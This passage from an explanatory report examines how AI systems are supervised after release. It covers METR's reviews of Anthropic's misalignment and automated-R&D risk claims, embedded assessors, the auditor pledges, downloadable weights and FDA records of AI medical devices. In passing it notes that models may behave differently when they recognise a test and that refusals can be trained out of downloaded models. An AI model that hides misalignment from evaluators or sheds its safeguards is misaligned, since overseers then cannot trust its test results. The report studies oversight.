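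Somebody inside the company also needs enough authority to act on a tester's doubts. The Code separates responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it, and checking that the whole arrangement works. One way to comply is to assign monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

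### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside organisations now check some of what developers conclude about their own models. The most detailed public example concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July. One part deals with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. It rates the risk of catastrophe as low, up from very low in February.

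Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

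Good test results are weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced them too. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any tests, that a model is dangerously misaligned. If a safe model passes the tests 90% of the time and a misaligned one passes 60% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 7%. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's report acknowledges that this may happen more often than the company believes.

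If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough to do great harm, that reassurance no longer applies to a more capable model. The evidence for one version should therefore not carry over to the next, even if the training methods and safeguards stay the same.

The October review was light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more non-public data and addressed the danger that AI speeds up AI research itself. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

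These two findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. A plausible case that a model has crossed the threshold should therefore normally be enough to start extra precautions. Anthropic both sets this threshold and judges whether its models have reached it, and it had revised the threshold since its previous Risk Report. When a developer changes a threshold, it should have to say whether its models had reached the old one.

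### Embedded assessors

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

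The rules on publication matter as much as the access:

| Check | What the checker can examine | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| METR's November work on AI research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
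| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Subjects within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Outside evaluators under the EU Code | The model, including the version with the fewest safeguards | The developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days |

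When an outside evaluator sees more confidential information, its public report may have to leave out more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, out of concern that the information could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

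SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has still criticized Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR can only publish and depends on Anthropic for access. Its findings would matter more if a regulator acted on them, for instance if they gave the EU's scientific panel grounds for a qualified alert.

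### The auditors due by the end of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, extends outside checks to more developers. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

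The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for the auditors. Until then, an auditor can mainly check whether a company follows its own rules, which provides little assurance if those rules are weak. Anthropic describes the pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators", so a company may be able to count an organisation it already works with. Neither description explains what happens if an auditor finds a serious problem and the company disagrees.

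### Models that anyone can download

If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, it could not have reversed the update. People who have downloaded a model run their own copies, so the developer can only ask them to accept a correction or stop using the model. They can also write their own system prompt and remove the model's refusals with further training. The developer has no record of how people use these copies, so it may not learn that anything is wrong.

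The Code suggests releasing such a model in stages. The developer can first offer it through its own servers and publish the weights only if monitoring goes well. A fault like sycophancy would probably appear within days. But this stage reveals much less about what people could do after removing the safeguards, so the developer should test a version without them before publishing the weights.

Publishing one model can also change the rules for others. A developer that has signed the Code does not have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense when a thief could download something better. It is riskier if the unprotected model is weaker in general but stronger at one dangerous task, and the Code's main text does not explain how to compare two such models.

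After a model is published, supervisors can still oversee the companies that use it. If the triage tool runs on a downloaded model, the hospital can suspend the tool, and the tool's maker has the same duties as with any other model. Companies that run the model for paying customers can switch to a corrected version or cut off a customer who misuses it. The original developer can publish a warning and a repaired model, but each user has to notice the warning and decide to act. The triage tool's maker should therefore record exactly which version it uses and assign someone to watch for such warnings.

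Downloadable weights have some advantages for supervision. Independent researchers can test the model without the developer's permission, and investigators can replay a failure years later on the same version. No supplier can replace the model without the tool maker's knowledge.

None of this restrains someone who runs a private copy to do harm. An authority may be able to find and prosecute that person, but it cannot change how the model behaves for the next person who runs a private copy.

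## How well supervision after release has worked

Medical devices provide the most data on how supervision of AI works in practice. By 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Most came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker doesn't have to test the device on patients first, so safety depends heavily on someone noticing problems after release.

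### What the 9% figure counts

A review of the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI healthcare devices found that 62 of them, or 9.0%, contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. Dolin and colleagues describe this more broadly, writing that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for such surveillance. A company can monitor its device without mentioning a prospective study in the summary, so the figure doesn't show that the other 91% go unmonitored.

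Every device maker in the United States must already collect feedback and handle complaints. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, two trade associations argue that these duties are enough and that AI needs no separate monitoring framework. But complaints work best for faults that users can see, and users can't see a rise in the triage tool's miss rate. In December 2025, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA for risk-based standards for measuring how devices perform after deployment.

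### Recalls of AI devices

Three research teams have matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers devices cleared by July 2023. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) use later versions of the list.

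| Study | Devices | Devices recalled | Number or timing of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 recalls |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of clearance |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Median of 458 days from approval to recall |

The samples overlap heavily, so adding these figures would count many cases more than once. The reasons for the recalls also range from a missing warning on a label to software that gives the wrong dose.

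The 43% figure exaggerates how early recalls happen, because devices cleared recently have only had time for early ones. Lee and colleagues account for this by estimating how long devices go without a recall. Companies recalled about 3.4% of devices in the first year after clearance, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that. The yearly rate fell from 3.4% to about 1.6% and then to 0.9%. This decline supports watching a device most closely just after release, as Utah does with its staged reviews.

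In the sample studied by Ren and colleagues, devices with weaker evidence at clearance had a higher recall rate. Companies recalled 17 of 218 devices without a clinical performance study (7.8%) and 13 of 505 with one (2.6%). However, the two groups may contain different kinds of device, which matters because the recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, they estimate that a typical radiology device with both software and hardware has a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

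Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. They adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware. The evidence therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that more testing before clearance would prevent some recalls. If so, the weakness is in how the FDA clears devices, and recalls are how supervision after release corrects it.

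Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that large companies have more units in use and better systems for finding faults.

The same study shows poor follow-through on recalls. When it ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them for more than three years, though not every unit in an open recall is necessarily still faulty. This backlog is a poor argument against supervision itself, because deadlines and more staff could reduce it.

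### What the reports contain

American medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The rule already covers some near misses. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023.

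Two product categories, which include a system that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood glucose, account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The four largest categories in Babic and colleagues' breakdown contain only 82% of the reports, so their claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% can't be right if each device belongs to one category. Still, most AI devices have no reports. Lin and colleagues found reports for only 36 of the 691 devices they studied.

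A device with many reports isn't necessarily dangerous. Its maker may simply be more diligent, as Babic and colleagues point out, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. It also lacks much of what an investigator would need:

| Information | Missing for AI devices | Missing for medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
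| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The categories can also be misleading. Two of the 943 reports are classified as deaths, both involving users of the glucose monitor. In one, the caller later made clear that the death was unrelated to the device. In the other, the user had many health problems and nothing indicated that the device was involved.

Most of the problems with the FDA's reporting system come from its design. The FDA built it for hardware such as stents and hip implants, which can break. Staff may not know how to report a triage tool that works worse for older patients, because nothing has broken. The FDA could add fields for the software version, the patient group and the number of uses, but someone would still have to notice the problem.

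Many recalls seem to have begun without a public report. Ren and colleagues found no matching report or safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Either the makers discovered the faults in other ways, or reports existed that the researchers could not match to the devices.

Recalls were far more common among devices with reports. In Lin and colleagues' sample, companies recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reports (39%) and 26 of the 655 without (4%). These percentages don't show whether the reports came before the recalls, and a recall can itself prompt users to report problems. The link is therefore only weak evidence that reports give early warning.

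### The FDA's contract with ECRI

On 3 December 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that works on healthcare safety, announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI medical devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026).

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said two weeks earlier that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build a framework for measuring AI performance over time, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026) adds that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards.

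The FDA is still developing methods to monitor AI-enabled medical devices after release. Its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on how to detect changes in a device's inputs, monitor its outputs and understand why its performance changes.

Measurements from several hospitals could provide two things the reports lack: the number of patients on whom a device was used and a common definition of failure. But hospitals that volunteer for such a project probably monitor their tools better than most, so the results could make AI devices look safer than they are in a small hospital with no data team.

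Schabacker also asked who has the authority to take a device offline, a question that each hospital still has to answer for itself.

### Medicines approved early

Medicines have a longer record of supervision after release. The FDA can approve a drug early based on a substitute measure, such as shrinking tumours, if the company promises to confirm later that patients benefit. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had incomplete confirmatory studies, and that 35 of those 104 had at least one study past its planned completion date. The other 69 were not yet late, so counting all 104 as late would overstate the delays. This record is better than the one Carpenter cites for promised follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008.

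In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of those uses.

| Outcome | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 |
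| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still undecided | 7 |

At least nine uses received regular approval without evidence that patients lived longer or better. Of the 26 uses without such evidence, at most ten (38%) had been withdrawn.

A negative result can also take years to have an effect. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial published in 2019 found that it did not work, but the manufacturer contested its removal, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023.

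These delays come largely from the rule that a drug stays on the market until the FDA removes it. If permission had lapsed without a positive result, the manufacturer would have had to justify keeping Makena on sale. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances for AI devices should similarly expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Congress has partly fixed the problem for drugs by allowing the FDA, since December 2022, to require that a confirmatory study be under way before it grants early approval. Future drugs may therefore do better than the older figures suggest.

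It is unclear how far this record applies to AI. A cancer trial may need years to measure survival, whereas a hospital can often learn within weeks whether the triage tool missed an urgent patient. But the drug stays the same during the trial, while an AI company may replace its model before a study is finished.

### Harm that nobody reports

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reported side effects with estimates of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI devices. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a review, predicted particularly low reporting of indirect harm, such as a wrong result that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, but had not yet measured this.

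A survey gives some idea of the reason. In August 2026, when ECRI extended its voluntary reporting network to AI, it published answers from 124 people:

- 31% had encountered a wrong or misleading AI output.
- 35% were unsure whether they had.
- 9% said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

The survey is too small to give a national rate, and people who had seen an error may have been more likely to answer. The second figure is the most useful, because people who can't tell that an output is wrong won't report it, however simple the form is.

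Under-reporting is a strong argument against relying on reports alone, but a weaker one against supervision that includes regular checks of a random sample of cases. These checks take up doctors' time, so whether they are done depends mostly on funding.

### Alerts that nobody acts on

A tool can issue many warnings and still be of little use. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, used 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan to test a sepsis warning tool that many American hospitals were using. The tool issued a warning in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

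The study did not measure how staff responded, but research on other warnings suggests they may ignore many of them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of these decisions were probably right, since the software often warned about minor or irrelevant risks. But doctors who dismiss many harmless alerts may start dismissing alerts without reading them.

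Supervisors face the same danger with flags. Suppose a hospital has 50 AI tools and runs 20 statistical tests on each, covering different patient groups and kinds of error. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the hospital should expect 50 false flags a year, or about one a week. Cutting the chance to 1% reduces this to ten a year, though real problems then take longer to detect. The hospital could also combine related alarms into one case and limit the strictest monitoring to tools that could seriously harm someone.

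These measures can reduce the problem but not remove it, because any monitor that can detect small declines will sometimes raise a false alarm. Human review of each output has a related weakness. Health Data Management reports Schabacker's doubts about requiring a clinician to look at every X-ray that an AI tool has interpreted. A clinician can satisfy the rule with a quick glance, and the hospital doesn't know how many serious errors the clinician catches unless it audits the reviews.

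### What authorities can handle

More money does not always lead to more supervision. For example, the US road safety agency's defects office grew by more than half without opening noticeably more investigations. How an authority uses its staff, records its decisions and sets its deadlines can matter as much as its budget.

Warnings can also be slow to reach the public after an authority learns of a problem. ECRI's *FDA expanded its Early Alert pilot communication program for medical devices* describes an attempt to shorten this delay. The FDA can now warn hospitals and patients about a potentially serious risk before a formal recall. This simple improvement lets hospitals take their own precautions while the investigation continues.

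The EU's AI Act has almost no record to judge because its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Early signs of the capacity to supervise are mixed. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and the Commission was slow to appoint the scientific panel. In 2025, the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but some of them work on research and innovation policy rather than enforcement. The July 2026 amendments then gave the office many more systems to supervise. The office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents, which shows that it can follow up a few prominent cases, but it is unknown whether it could handle hundreds.

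A shortage of staff would also weaken approval before release, because the authority would either keep useful products waiting or approve them after a superficial check. In supervision after release, dangerous products stay on the market when the authority has too few people to investigate them. Understaffed supervision is therefore most dangerous when a system can do severe harm and remains in use by default.

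### Harms that approval missed

Every recalled device in the three studies had passed the FDA's review. The faults Lin and colleagues list include scans that appeared flipped, software that underestimated a radiation dose, and a scanner loud enough to risk damaging patients' hearing. Supervision after release caught these problems, which the review had missed.

That check was often light. Fewer than half of the summaries that Lin and colleagues read gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300 people. Even if no one in a sample of 300 were harmed, a harm rate of 1% would still be plausible. Only six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three reported outcomes for patients. These recalls therefore show the limits of a lenient approval system, and a stricter one might have prevented some.

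Drugs provide a better test of strict approval, because companies normally have to run clinical trials first. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later received a serious new warning or safety communication from the FDA or were withdrawn for safety reasons, but only three were withdrawn. Supervision thus found important risks that the trials had missed, and in most cases doctors could keep using the drug with better information.

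Supervision can also catch failures in systems that never needed approval. The sepsis tool was in use at many hospitals without FDA clearance when Wong and colleagues tested it. They found its weakness by comparing its warnings with what happened to patients, a check any large hospital could have made earlier. The case supports both monitoring and requiring a local test before a hospital relies on a tool.

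### Comparisons the data cannot support

None of these studies can show whether approval or supervision prevents more harm. American medical devices go through both, and no similar group of devices went through only one. Comparing countries would not show this either, because a country with stricter approval may also have better hospitals or more thorough reporting.

Recall rates are a poor measure of safety. If 5% of devices are recalled, the other 95% may work well, or many of them may have faults that nobody has found. If the ECRI project improves detection, recalls may rise even as patients become safer. Lee and colleagues report that the share of AI device recalls that happened in the first year was about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. But AI devices are newer on average, which alone raises the share of early recalls, so this doesn't show that they fail twice as often.

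Trends can mislead in the same way. Lin and colleagues found adverse-event reports for 2.0% of devices cleared since 2021, compared with 7.1% of older ones. The newer devices may be safer, but there has also been less time for anyone to report adverse events involving them.

Hospitals could produce better evidence by introducing monitoring in stages. Suppose 40 hospitals use the same triage tool and all agree to start weekly checks within a year. If 20 hospitals chosen at random start immediately and the rest start six months later, researchers can compare how many urgent patients each group misses during those six months. They would have to measure missed patients the same way at all 40 hospitals, for instance from later medical records, because hospitals with weekly checks would otherwise record more misses just because they were looking for them.
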